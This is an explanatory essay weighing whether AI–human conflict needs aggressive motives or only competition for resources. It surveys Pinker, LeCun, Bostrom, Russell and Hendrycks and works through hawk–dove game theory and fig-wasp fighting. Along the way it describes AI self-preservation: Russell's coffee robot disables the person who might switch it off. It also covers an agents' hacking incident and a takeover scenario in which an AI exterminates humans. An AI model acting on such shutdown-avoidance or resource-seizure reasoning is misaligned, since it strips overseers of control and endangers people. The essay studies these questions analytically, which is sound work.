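# Does conflict between AI and humans require aggressive motives, or only competition for resources?

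## The dispute over AI and aggression

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what would lead a machine to fight humans. The motive view holds that fighting requires aggressive states such as anger, hatred or an urge to dominate, which evolution gave to some animals but which there is no reason to expect in a computer. The resource view holds that a goal and a shortage of resources are enough. A machine that needs land, electricity or hardware that people also want has a reason to push them aside, whether or not it feels anything about them.

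The answer affects how AI can be made safe. If conflict requires aggression, developers can prevent it by leaving aggression out, which may take no effort, since few people expect hatred to arise in a program by accident. But if competition is enough, a machine without hostility can still be a deadly rival. Safety then has to come from the machine's goals, from limits on what it can take, or from terms that both sides prefer to fighting.

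### The motive view

The best-known phrase for the view that conflict requires aggressive motives comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Answering a 2015 question from the website Edge.org about machines that think, he wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The science writer Michael Shermer repeated the passage with approval in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), along with Pinker's suggestion that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no wish to kill innocents or rule anybody.

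Pinker gives the reasoning behind the phrase in his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal itself comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that people confuse the two because the competitive process of natural selection produced a primate whose reasoning comes packaged with goals "such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". An engineer who builds the reasoning does not get the goals along with it. Pinker treats amassing resources, like dominance, as a quirk of one evolved species, which the resource view denies.

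The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument the same year in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that organisms have a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants. AI systems did not evolve through natural selection, so they never needed the instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others without making it want to. They noted that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance. Female orangutans do not seek dominance, though competing males sometimes fight. Zador and LeCun inferred from these intelligent species that the drive to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

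Zador and LeCun's animal examples support the claim that a creature can be intelligent without craving rank, but they are weaker evidence that such a creature would leave its rivals alone. By their own account, male elephants fight because only the strongest get to mate. Mating opportunities are scarce, and hormones are part of how elephants come to fight over them.

Neither LeCun nor Pinker has softened his position since. LeCun, who now runs the company AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The interview followed several incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun said, and he blamed badly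 designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such programs. He may well be right about what went wrong. His explanation also partly supports the other side, because by his account the agents broke into another company's systems while carrying out a task, with no urge to dominate anyone.

LeCun's recent statements rely more on arguments about ability and engineering than on arguments about instinct. In the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) writes that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on October 12, called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. According to 박, he also argued that no all-powerful system will appear overnight because progress comes gradually across many fields.

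The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips. He first argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he needs only the fact that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that they will at some point surpass humans. This exchange is about whether AI could win a conflict with humans, and leaves open whether it would have a reason to start one. Motive was still at issue in late November, when Pinker appeared on Shermer's podcast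 and Shermer (2026) promoted the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, with the question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

### The resource view

In the scenario that Pinker most recently attacked, an AI kills people because they are in its way, without any aggressive motive. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, building around the human population. Eventually it finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment" and kills them with biological weapons.

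The argument behind such stories goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he concluded that without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, though nobody had programmed it to do so. Almost any goal requires matter, energy, space and time, and a system with more of them can usually pursue its goal better. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked in a much-repeated line that an AI that neither hates nor loves people could still use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

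The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into two theses in 2012 and expanded them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Pinker says much the same when he separates being smart from wanting something, so the two camps agree on this point. They disagree about Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and to keep others from stopping them.

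Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered an example in an online exchange with LeCun and Zador after their article came out. A robot's only aim is to fetch coffee. A person nearby might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Adding numbers to his example shows when the robot does better by pressing the button. Let delivered coffee be worth 1 to the robot and failure 0. Let *p* be the chance that the person switches it off, and *c* the amount that pressing the button subtracts from the robot's payoff. The robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 − *c* if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is greater than *c*. If *p* is 5% and *c* is 0.01, the robot expects 0.95 by leaving the person alone and 0.99 by pressing.

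Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct to disable its off button. The same reasoning applies if its task is to collect stamps or cure cancer instead of fetching coffee. A spare battery would also raise its chance of finishing the task, so the robot has a reason to take one, even if somebody else needs it.

LeCun replied that the robot's reason to stay on ends once the coffee arrives. He thought only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and that designers could always add more safeguards when they saw bad behaviour. In the example, they would add a penalty *h* for harming the person, and the robot would then press the button only if *p* exceeded *c* + *h*. Russell would probably accept the algebra. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can ensure that a real machine's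 objective contains *h*, that *h* is large enough, and that it covers harms nobody thought of in advance.

LeCun regards this as ordinary engineering, whereas *The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky (2025), treats it as unsolved. The paper argues that an AI far more capable than people will very probably pursue goals, that with present methods these will very probably be the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. The argument does not assume that the AI is hostile towards people.

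Pinker also objects that the paperclip story and others like it are self-refuting. They assume that humans are gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that the AI is brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. The point about testing is fair and resembles LeCun's. The point about stupidity conflicts with Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation, because a machine can understand what people meant and still not want it. Pinker answers that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals, but that ability protects people only if their welfare is one of the goals.

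### Does every goal lead to the same means?

The coffee robot example shows that some goals, in some situations, give a machine a reason to disable people. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a wide range of goals would give it such a reason. Philosophers have questioned this broader claim.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on, which keeps *n* other final states within reach. If its preferences among all *n* + 1 states are random, with none favoured in advance, shutdown is its favourite with probability 1/(*n* + 1). When *n* is 9, nine in ten such agents have a reason to stay on.

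In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow also imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires and used decision theory to work out how it would tend to choose. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more choices open later. He did not find a general bias towards acquiring resources or improving itself. An agent with random desires about every detail of the world is, for example, as likely to want oil left in the ground as pumped out. Gallow concluded that the three biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe.

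One reply is that companies build machines to write software, run laboratories and make money, not to have random desires, and all of that work consumes electricity and hardware. The bias towards keeping options open also matters more than Gallow's conclusion suggests, since money and computing power can be saved for many later uses, and a person with an off switch can remove every option at once. But this reply is about the goals that training actually produces, which have to be observed, rather than all possible goals. Gallow would probably accept this, since he remarks that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair", a line that Arepo (2026) uses as an epigraph in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*.

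David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) argues that proofs like Turner's do not show that an agent would pursue power so far that humanity loses control. Thorstad distinguishes this claim from two weaker ones, that power is useful to an agent and that the agent will pursue it. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár had already closed part of the gap between these claims in 2023, though their result concerns avoiding shutdown, which is far short of seizing land. They assumed that a trained agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, and proved that under simplifying conditions such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation.

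Arepo, writing under a pseudonym, goes further than either philosopher, arguing that the concept is so unclear that it may never have yielded a real prediction, and that its predictions, on their best reading, describe AI behaviour poorly. Arepo also objects to using the concept to explain the Hugging Face attack. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) extends Pinker's charge of projection to the resource view itself. According to its summary, stories about AI commandeering resources reveal more about people than about language models.

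These criticisms seriously weaken the view that conflict is the default outcome for nearly every goal, but they give much less support to the view that conflict requires aggressive motives. One clear case of deadly fighting without aggression would refute the second view, however rare such cases are. The opposite view, that competition is always enough to cause conflict, is just as easy to refute, because it is false if rivals who want the same thing regularly share it, divide it or walk away.

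### Motives, payoffs and kinds of competition

Some of the disagreement comes from using "aggression" to mean three different things. The first is wanting to hurt or dominate someone for its own sake, as in hatred, cruelty or the pleasure of rank. Pinker's alpha male is aggressive in this sense. The second is a state, such as anger or fear, that makes an attack more likely without making harm a goal. Researchers have found internal representations of emotions in language models that affect what the models do. The third is doing harm purely as a means, as when a householder poisons ants without any grudge against them.

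Psychologists have long distinguished hostile aggression, which is harm for its own sake, from instrumental aggression, which is harm as a means to another end, though Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson objected in 2001 that many real acts mix the two. In this dispute, an aggressive motive is an inner state that makes harming or dominating a rival attractive in itself, or that makes an agent readier to attack. The resource view predicts harm done only as a means, which involves no such motive, so showing that an AI has no alpha-male psychology does not refute it.

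Biologists distinguish between how a behaviour benefits an animal and what triggers it. Ernst Mayr illustrated this in 1961 with a warbler that left its summer home in New Hampshire one night in late August. The bird left because it ate insects and would starve there in winter, but also because the days had shortened and a cold front had come through. Both explanations are true, and neither replaces the other. In fighting, the benefit is food or territory, while the trigger may be anger or testosterone. Evolutionary game theory models fighting using only its effects on survival and reproduction, without reference to inner states.

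Zador and LeCun's argument concerns the triggers of aggression, and they are right that AI lacks the evolutionary history that produced these triggers in animals. But where attacking would advance its goal, a planning system might choose to attack by calculation, as the coffee robot does. The advantage is harmless if the system cannot take it into account. Even if seizing a power station would help a chess program, the program could not plan to do so, because its calculations cover only the board.

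Competition also comes in two kinds. In interference competition, one party harms a rival directly or shuts it out of a resource, as when an animal drives another from a carcass. In exploitation competition, one party harms a rival only by using up what the rival needs, as when one tree shades another. Consensus-1 does both. Its solar panels take land that people could have used, and months later it releases the weapons. Exploitation alone can kill without an attack or a decision to fight, so a death toll alone does not show whether there was a conflict in the ordinary sense. Yudkowsky's remark about atoms describes something closer to predation, where the rival's body is the resource.

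Animals, microbes and present-day language models all provide cases in which rivals compete for the same thing. Four questions make these cases comparable. The first is whether an aggressive motive was present, and in which sense. The second is what was at stake, and how its value compared with the harm from losing a fight. The third is whether the weaker side could retreat or settle, or had nothing left to lose. The fourth is whether any deaths occurred.

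## The hawk–dove game

The hawk–dove game is a mathematical model of two animals that want the same thing, such as a mate or a territory. It predicts how often they will fight in earnest and how often one will give way. The model contains only the value of the prize, the harm from losing a fight, and the assumption that behaviour spreads if it leads to more offspring. Biologists built it to explain why rivals with strong reasons to compete so rarely kill each other, so it is relevant to both sides of the dispute about AI.

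Most fights between animals of the same species end without serious injury. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, the biologists Maynard Smith and Price (1973) explain why this is puzzling. The winner of a fight between two males gains mates, rank or territory and so leaves more offspring than the loser, which means natural selection ought to produce deadly weapons and males that use them to the full. But in many snake species, males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks clash antlers but hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx's horns point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

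The best-known account of animal fighting at the time came from the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz. In *On Aggression*, published in English in 1966, Lorenz described aggression as a drive that builds up inside the animal, somewhat as hunger does, and pushes it to fight even with little provocation. He wrote that heavily armed species had also evolved inhibitions against killing their own kind, and he thought both the drive and the restraint served the survival of the species. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, traces the usual explanation of the restraint to Julian Huxley, who argued that a species whose members used dangerous weapons on each other would be less likely to survive.

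The trouble with this explanation is that selection acts mostly between individuals. Suppose all the males of a snake species wrestle harmlessly until one is born that bites. It wins its contests and fathers more young, so its biting descendants take over, even if that harms the species. Maynard Smith and Price accepted that selection between groups can favour restraint, but only in rather special circumstances. They looked for an explanation in which restraint benefits the animal that shows it.

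### Retaliation in the computer contest

Maynard Smith and Price used a computer to simulate contests between equally strong animals that took turns to move. At each turn an animal could fight conventionally, which hurt nobody, fight dangerously, or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, who then withdrew. An animal gained 60 points for winning, and lost 100 for a serious injury and 2 for a scratch. An animal that escaped serious injury also gained up to 20 points for the time and energy it saved in a short contest.

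The animals followed one of five strategies. A "mouse" fought conventionally and ran as soon as its opponent did anything dangerous. A "hawk" fought dangerously until it was injured or its opponent fled. A "bully" attacked dangerously but backed down from anyone who hit back. A "retaliator" fought conventionally and answered a dangerous move with another. A "prober-retaliator" did the same, except that one time in twenty it tried a dangerous move of its own and kept going if the opponent did not reply in kind. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. These are the average scores that each strategy earned against two kinds of opponent:

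| Strategy | Against a hawk | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-retaliator | −20.1 | 26.9 |

In a population of hawks, a mouse scores 19.5 while the hawks around it lose 19.5 each, so mice can spread. In a population of retaliators, no other strategy scores higher, because retaliators almost never hurt each other but fight back against hawks. A male that retreats uninjured also loses little, since he can compete for another female later. Restraint can therefore spread because it benefits the individual, whether or not it benefits the species.

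But mice do as well as retaliators in a population of retaliators, so their numbers can drift upwards, and once they exceed about 7%, probing for them becomes advantageous. J. S. Gale and Lindon Eaves showed that the same five strategies have a second stable outcome, a mixture of hawks and bullies. Maynard Smith and Parker accepted this correction in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). Animals with the same weapons and the same potential gains could therefore end up in either state, depending on how their ancestors behaved.

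Maynard Smith and Price also found two changes that make total war the stable strategy. One is to raise the chance of injury from a single dangerous move from 10% to 90%. Whoever strikes first then usually wins, and retaliation is no longer a deterrent because the victim is rarely able to fight back. The other is to make retreat as harmful as serious injury, as it would be for an animal that fights only once in its life and whose chance to breed depends on that fight.

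In their 1973 paper, Maynard Smith and Price considered anger as a possible tactic. The best response to a hawk is to retreat at once, so an animal gains if its rivals take it for a hawk. They suggested that this may be why some threat displays look like uncontrollable rage. A bluff stops working once rivals learn to discount it, and an animal might then do better to be truly reckless in a way that it cannot fake. Their example was bull elephants in musth, a periodic state in which a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away. If they were right, an aggressive motive can evolve because it helps win resources, which makes it harder to treat motives and competition as rival explanations.

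### Deriving the share of hawks

The simpler game that textbooks use has only two strategies. Maynard Smith told Web of Stories in an interview that he invented it in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when "hawks" and "doves" were everyday words for the two sides of the argument. A hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt. A dove displays, and retreats if the other animal escalates. V is the value of the prize and C the cost of losing an escalated fight. The table gives the average payoff to the animal on the left:

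| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the prize and the dove leaves unhurt. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the prize and neither is hurt.

Let *p* be the share of hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. A hawk can expect *p*(V − C)/2 + (1 − *p*)V from a meeting, and a dove can expect (1 − *p*)V/2. The hawk's expected payoff minus the dove's is (V − *p*C)/2, so hawks do better than doves when *p* is below V/C and worse when it is above. When V is less than C, the share of hawks settles at V/C. When V is greater than C, hawks do better whatever their share, and the whole population becomes hawks.

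If V is 20 and C is 100, 20% of the animals are hawks. A fight needs two hawks, so only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of meetings become fights. The same result holds if there are no fixed types and each animal escalates one time in five. If V then rises to 120 and C stays at 100, every meeting becomes a fight.

| V, with C = 100 | Share of hawks | Meetings that escalate | Average payoff | Payoff if all were doves |
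|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 8 | 10 |
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 80 | 80% | 64% | 8 | 40 |
| 120 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 60 |

A population competing for a prize of 80 does no better than one competing for a prize of 20, because losses from fighting cancel out the difference. When the prize is 120, each hawk averages 10, though each animal would average 60 if all played dove. But no hawk gains by switching to dove alone, because a dove among hawks gets nothing. For this reason, Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, warned against treating the game as a proof of restraint. The game predicts less violence than a war of all against all, but much more than would be best for the population.

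Abundance can lead to escalation in the hawk–dove game, although the resource view of AI conflict often starts from scarcity. Escalation depends on how much the prize is worth (V) compared with the cost of a fight (C), and abundance can raise V. In *Evolution of Aggression in Consumer-Resource Models*, Galanthay, Křivan and colleagues (2023) let V grow with the amount of food in the environment, and in their simplest version a rich environment produces a population of only hawks. In a more detailed version, animals also spend time searching for food, eating and fighting. There, when deaths from other causes are rare, hawks live alone in poorer environments and doves join them only in the richest. Galanthay and colleagues built that version partly because V and C are hard to measure in real animals, so biologists have struggled to test the original game against data.

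The game models what an animal gains by escalating but not what triggers the attack, so it also cannot show that real animals escalate without any aggressive state. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, recalled that students of animal behaviour used to explain everything by differences in motivation. He once had to point out to them that when a cheetah catches an antelope, the antelope's failure to escape is not due to a lack of motivation.

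### Unequal rivals

AI and humanity are unlikely to be equally strong for long, and rival animals seldom are either. Maynard Smith and Parker extended the game to rivals of unequal fighting ability. If a party wins an escalated fight with probability *x*, its expected payoff from fighting an opponent that fights back is *x*V − (1 − *x*)C. Retreating yields 0, so fighting is better when *x*V is greater than (1 − *x*)C.

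If V = 20 and C = 100 again, but the strong side wins nine fights in ten, it can expect 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 from a fight. The weak side can expect 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 100 = −88, so it retreats, the strong side takes the prize, and nobody is hurt. Equal rivals fought at every meeting when V was raised to 120, but here the weak side would still retreat, because fighting would lose it 78 on average. With these odds, it could expect to gain from fighting only if V were more than nine times C.

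The opposite rule, that the stronger animal gives way, can also be stable. If C is 200 instead of 100, even the stronger side loses by fighting a determined opponent, since 18 − 20 = −2. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that this happens in nature, because a population that began by ignoring differences in strength would be more likely to arrive at the ordinary rule. Still, a weaker party can keep what it has if fighting would do the stronger side enough harm.

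Strength can settle a contest peacefully only if the rivals know who is stronger. Biologists call gathering this information assessment. In 1974 Geoffrey Parker argued that much ritual fighting serves this purpose, and he named fighting ability resource-holding potential. In 1983 Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled a fight as a series of imperfect measurements. Each push or bite gives both animals a noisy reading of their relative strength, and their estimates improve as the readings accumulate. In this sequential assessment model, as Green, Briffa and Cant summarise it in *Assessment during Intergroup Contests*, the loser gives up when it knows that it is weaker. Unevenly matched rivals should find out quickly who is stronger, while closely matched rivals should need long and harmful fights.

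An example from Maynard Smith and Parker shows how the quality of information affects the length of a fight. Two rams butt heads in rounds for a prize worth 10, and the loser of each round suffers increasing damage of 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16. If the stronger ram wins every round, a single defeat shows which ram is weaker, so the loser leaves at once. If the stronger ram wins only 70% to 80% of rounds, the stable strategy is to stay until one loses the third round. If the rams are equal, 28% leave on losing the first round and 72% stay until they lose the fourth, when the damage can exceed the value of the prize.

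Experiments support parts of this. In *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests*, researchers staged fights between fish with weight ratios from nearly 1 to almost 5, and contests were shorter when the weights were more unequal. Funnel-web spiders shake the web early in a fight, which reveals their weights, and the lighter one withdraws. Maynard Smith reports that gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can make it win.

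Some insect contests also depart from the theory. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games*, in American Scientist, reports that in damselfly duels the weaker male conceded more than nine times in ten, as the theory predicts, but close matches did not last longer than uneven ones. In *Assessment of strength and willingness to fight during aggressive encounters in crickets*, Hofmann and Schildberger (2001) found a larger departure. Heavier crickets won only about 70% of their fights even when they were much heavier, and the difference in weight affected neither how long a fight lasted nor how far it escalated. Hofmann and Schildberger concluded that a strong willingness to fight may help a cricket make up for being weaker.

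The payoff table also omits the particular signal that male crickets need to start a fight, whatever they stand to gain or lose. A cricket fight begins with the two males lashing each other with their antennae. When Hofmann and Schildberger removed both antennae from both males, no pairs fought, and in more than half of the pairs at least one male began courting the other. In the remaining pairs, one male retreated at once and the other displayed its dominance, so the surgery had not abolished aggression itself.

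Some contests involve no danger of injury. In the war of attrition, which Maynard Smith analysed in 1974, two animals display at each other until one gives up, and both use up time and energy. No fixed waiting time can be stable, because a rival that waits slightly longer would always win. The stable strategy is to give up at random, with a constant chance of 1/V per unit of effort, where V is the value of the prize and effort is measured in the same units. Each animal also does better if it conceals when it will leave, since a rival that knew could simply wait. On average each animal spends half the value of the prize, so two parties can use up everything they stood to gain between them without any attack or hostility.

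Rivals can avoid even this loss by following a convention, such as leaving the prize to whoever was there first. Male swallowtail butterflies in California hold hilltops where females come to mate, and a male that arrives at an occupied hilltop leaves after a brief challenge. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, keeping each in darkness on the days the other held it. When Gilbert released both on the same day, they fought for a long time and damaged each other. The fight required only that both males behave as owners, not any change in their strength or in the value of the hilltop.

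### When the loser cannot afford to retreat

Inequality prevents fights only if the weaker side can retreat and can bear the consequences. The payoff table gives a retreating animal 0, which assumes that retreat leaves its other prospects intact. Grafen pointed out that C measures the difference between the animal's future if it retreats and its future if it fights and loses. If retreat leaves it with almost no future, losing a fight can hardly make things worse, so C is close to zero.

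Grafen's example is a species that can breed only on a territory, where territories last a long time and empty ones are rare. If newcomers always respect the owner's claim, most will probably die without breeding, so a newcomer has good reason to attack even when it is likely to lose. Grafen called this the desperado effect. In the worked example, a weak side with one chance in ten of winning a prize of 20 begins to gain from fighting once C falls below about 2.2. The prize and the rival's strength haven't changed, but the weak side has less to lose. Some male fig wasps, whose fights are often lethal, are close to having nothing to lose.

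The effect depends on whether the losers expect to do better later. A young stag that gives way to its elders has a reason to stay alive, because it can win when it is older, but an animal that will always be small has no such reason. People facing a much more capable AI would be like the small animal, unless some arrangement guaranteed them a share of the resources.

Retreating avoids a fight, but it can still end very badly for the side that retreats. In the game, the strong side stops when it has the prize, and the weak side goes elsewhere. In the "AI 2027" scenario, the AI wants the land that people live on, so they have nowhere else to go, and each retreat brings the next contest closer. A low rate of fighting would then be little evidence that people were safe, because they might be yielding each time until they had nothing left.

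### Can software play the game?

The hawk–dove model requires only some process that finds the best reply to what others do, so it can apply to machines even if Zador and LeCun are right that AI has no aggressive instincts because it did not evolve. Biologists borrowed the theory from the study of reasoning players, and Maynard Smith wrote in 1989 that in his work with Price "natural selection replaces reason". Learning can also find the best reply. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Grewal, Hall and colleagues, 2013) models animals that estimate their relative strength from the results of earlier contests and use the estimate to guide later ones. A planning program could work out the payoffs directly, as the coffee robot does.

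The route still makes some difference. Maynard Smith remarked in 1974 that rational beings in a war of attrition would agree to toss a coin and have the loser leave at once, sparing both a long contest. Software could in principle do this far more easily than butterflies, provided each side trusted the other to accept the result.

V and C are harder to determine for a program. For animals, food, mates and wounds can all be measured by their effect on the number of surviving offspring. For a program, the measure is whatever objective it has acquired. It may have no objective that a resource would serve, in which case V is zero and there is no contest. C is just as uncertain. A program with many copies might lose little when people shut one down, so it would risk little by escalating. If people would respond by deleting every copy, C could be very large. Developers can influence both V and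 C, so LeCun's engineering could still affect the outcome even where his argument from instinct fails.

Selection could also act on AI directly, through competition among the companies that build it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that altruism appears only under limited conditions that AI development does not meet. He also argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise use to steer it. Developers will make many systems with different traits, and those that spread most widely will shape later systems.

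Hendrycks calls an AI trait "selfish" if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans, whatever the AI feels. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, gives the example of an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers, perhaps without believing it has done wrong. Another example is a system that helps people build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, which reduces human control. Neither example involves an aggressive motive, so the argument belongs to the resource view even though it uses the language of evolution.

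The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development looks more like the breeding of domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and have often chosen docile ones. AI companies likewise decide which models to copy, retrain or abandon, and their customers want systems that obey. Even fierce competition between companies could then favour obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become a grave danger if they went feral, reproducing on their own and competing without human supervision.

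Breeding is a good comparison, but it can produce aggression as well as gentleness. Dogs are gentler than wolves because people wanted gentle dogs, but people also bred cocks to fight. The traits that spread depend on what buyers reward, and buyers may reward a system that wins contracts or battles without noticing how it wins. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires more than selection. In the hawk–dove game, selection favours unlimited escalation only when V exceeds C, and it favours restraint when hawks reliably suffer for what they do. A company that withdraws a model for seizing resources selects against that behaviour, but it can do this only if it finds out.

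### Does the game predict coexistence with AI?

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply the hawk–dove game directly to humans and AI and reach a fairly hopeful conclusion. They expect a "dynamic balance" in which neither cooperation nor competition dominates, and the balance depends on how damaging conflict would be. They argue that an AI that pursues its objectives without constraint will provoke people to regulate or disconnect it, and that both sides will benefit if both show restraint.

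A stable mix of hawks and doves exists only if the cost of losing a fight, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V. With a prize of 20 and a cost of 100, four meetings in a hundred escalate. If the prize rises to 120, all of them do. An AI that valued control of the world's electricity above anything it could lose would therefore play hawk every time against an equally matched opponent. Evolutionary game theory does not supply the values of V and C for humans and AI, so it cannot by itself predict which outcome will occur.

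The prediction also depends on the players being nearly equal. When one side wins nine fights in ten, the predicted outcome is peaceful but unequal, because the weaker side gives up the prize. In Doreswamy and Horstmanshof's simulation, a more capable AI makes escalation more damaging and so pushes both sides towards restraint. That is plausible for the people, who would suffer more in a fight with a stronger opponent, but greater capability should improve the AI's odds and reduce the damage it suffers in a fight.

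Even if humans and AI were equally strong, the mixture would not last, because they can tell each other apart. The V/C result assumes a single population whose members cannot tell which of them should yield. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that when rivals always know which of two roles they occupy, the mixture becomes unstable, and one role ends up yielding to the other. Suppose V is 20, C is 100 and each side escalates 20% of the time. If people drop to 19%, the AI does better by always escalating, and people then do better by always retreating. If the AI drops first, it ends up yielding instead. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof allow for lopsided outcomes in their discussion of the war of attrition, but not in that of the hawk–dove game.

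In their simulation of chatbots that advise on health policy and regulation, Claude, Anthropic's model, tends to cooperate. They note that this fits how such models are now used, to aid human decisions. The result is weak evidence about a contest for land or power, because such an adviser has no prize to win from the people it advises.

The most useful part of their argument is the threat of disconnection, which is a form of the retaliator strategy. It can restrain an AI that has something to lose, as long as people can still carry it out after the AI's first hostile move. Maynard Smith and Price removed the ability to retaliate in their model by raising the chance of injury from one dangerous move to 90%, and striking first became the best policy.

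## Fig wasps and fights to the death

In some species of fig wasp, males regularly kill each other over mates. Female fig wasps lay their eggs inside figs, where the young develop. In many species the males have no wings. They mate with the winged females in the fig where they grew up, and die there after the females fly away. Such a male can mate only with the females in that fig, and he competes for them with every other male there. Males of the most violent species have armoured bodies and use their huge jaws to cut off rivals' legs and heads.

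The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who described these fights in 1979, reported one fig that held 15 females, 12 unhurt males and 42 males that were dead or dying of their wounds. Martyn Murray scored injuries on a scale from 0 to 8, with 0.5 for a lost antenna and 8 for a head or abdomen more than half severed, with the insides spilling out. Across 25 species from Malaysian figs, the share of males with the worst injuries ranged from under 1% to 48%. Injuries are an imperfect measure of fighting, since *Polymorphism and fighting in male fig wasps* reports some damage in peaceful species too, but accidents are unlikely to explain such wounds in nearly half the males of a species.

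Large animals with frightening weapons are usually much less deadly. Science News' *Fighting like an animal doesn't always mean a duel to the death* describes a study of male caribou in Alaska in which only six of about 1,308 sparring matches turned violent.

### When the future is worth little

In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar developed a version of their sequential assessment model in which a fight can end in death as well as retreat. They found that whether fights become fatal depends largely on how the value of the prize compares with the value of the future, which is what a contestant can expect to gain later if it gives up now and survives.

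A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the loser always dies, the winner is unhurt, and each party knows its chance *p* of winning. V is again the value of the prize, and F is the value of the future. A party that walks away keeps F. A party that fights gets V + F if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its expected payoff is *p*(V + F). Fighting is better when *p*(V + F) > F, or V > F(1 − *p*)/*p*.

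For equal rivals, *p* is one half, and V has to exceed F. A rival that wins nine fights in ten gains from fighting whenever V exceeds F/9, while its opponent needs a prize worth more than 9F. This is the condition for unequal rivals in the hawk–dove game with C set to F, because an animal that dies loses its whole future. The table gives the value that the prize has to exceed before a fight to the death is worthwhile:

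| Value of the future (F) | One chance in ten of winning | Even chance | Nine chances in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 1.1 |
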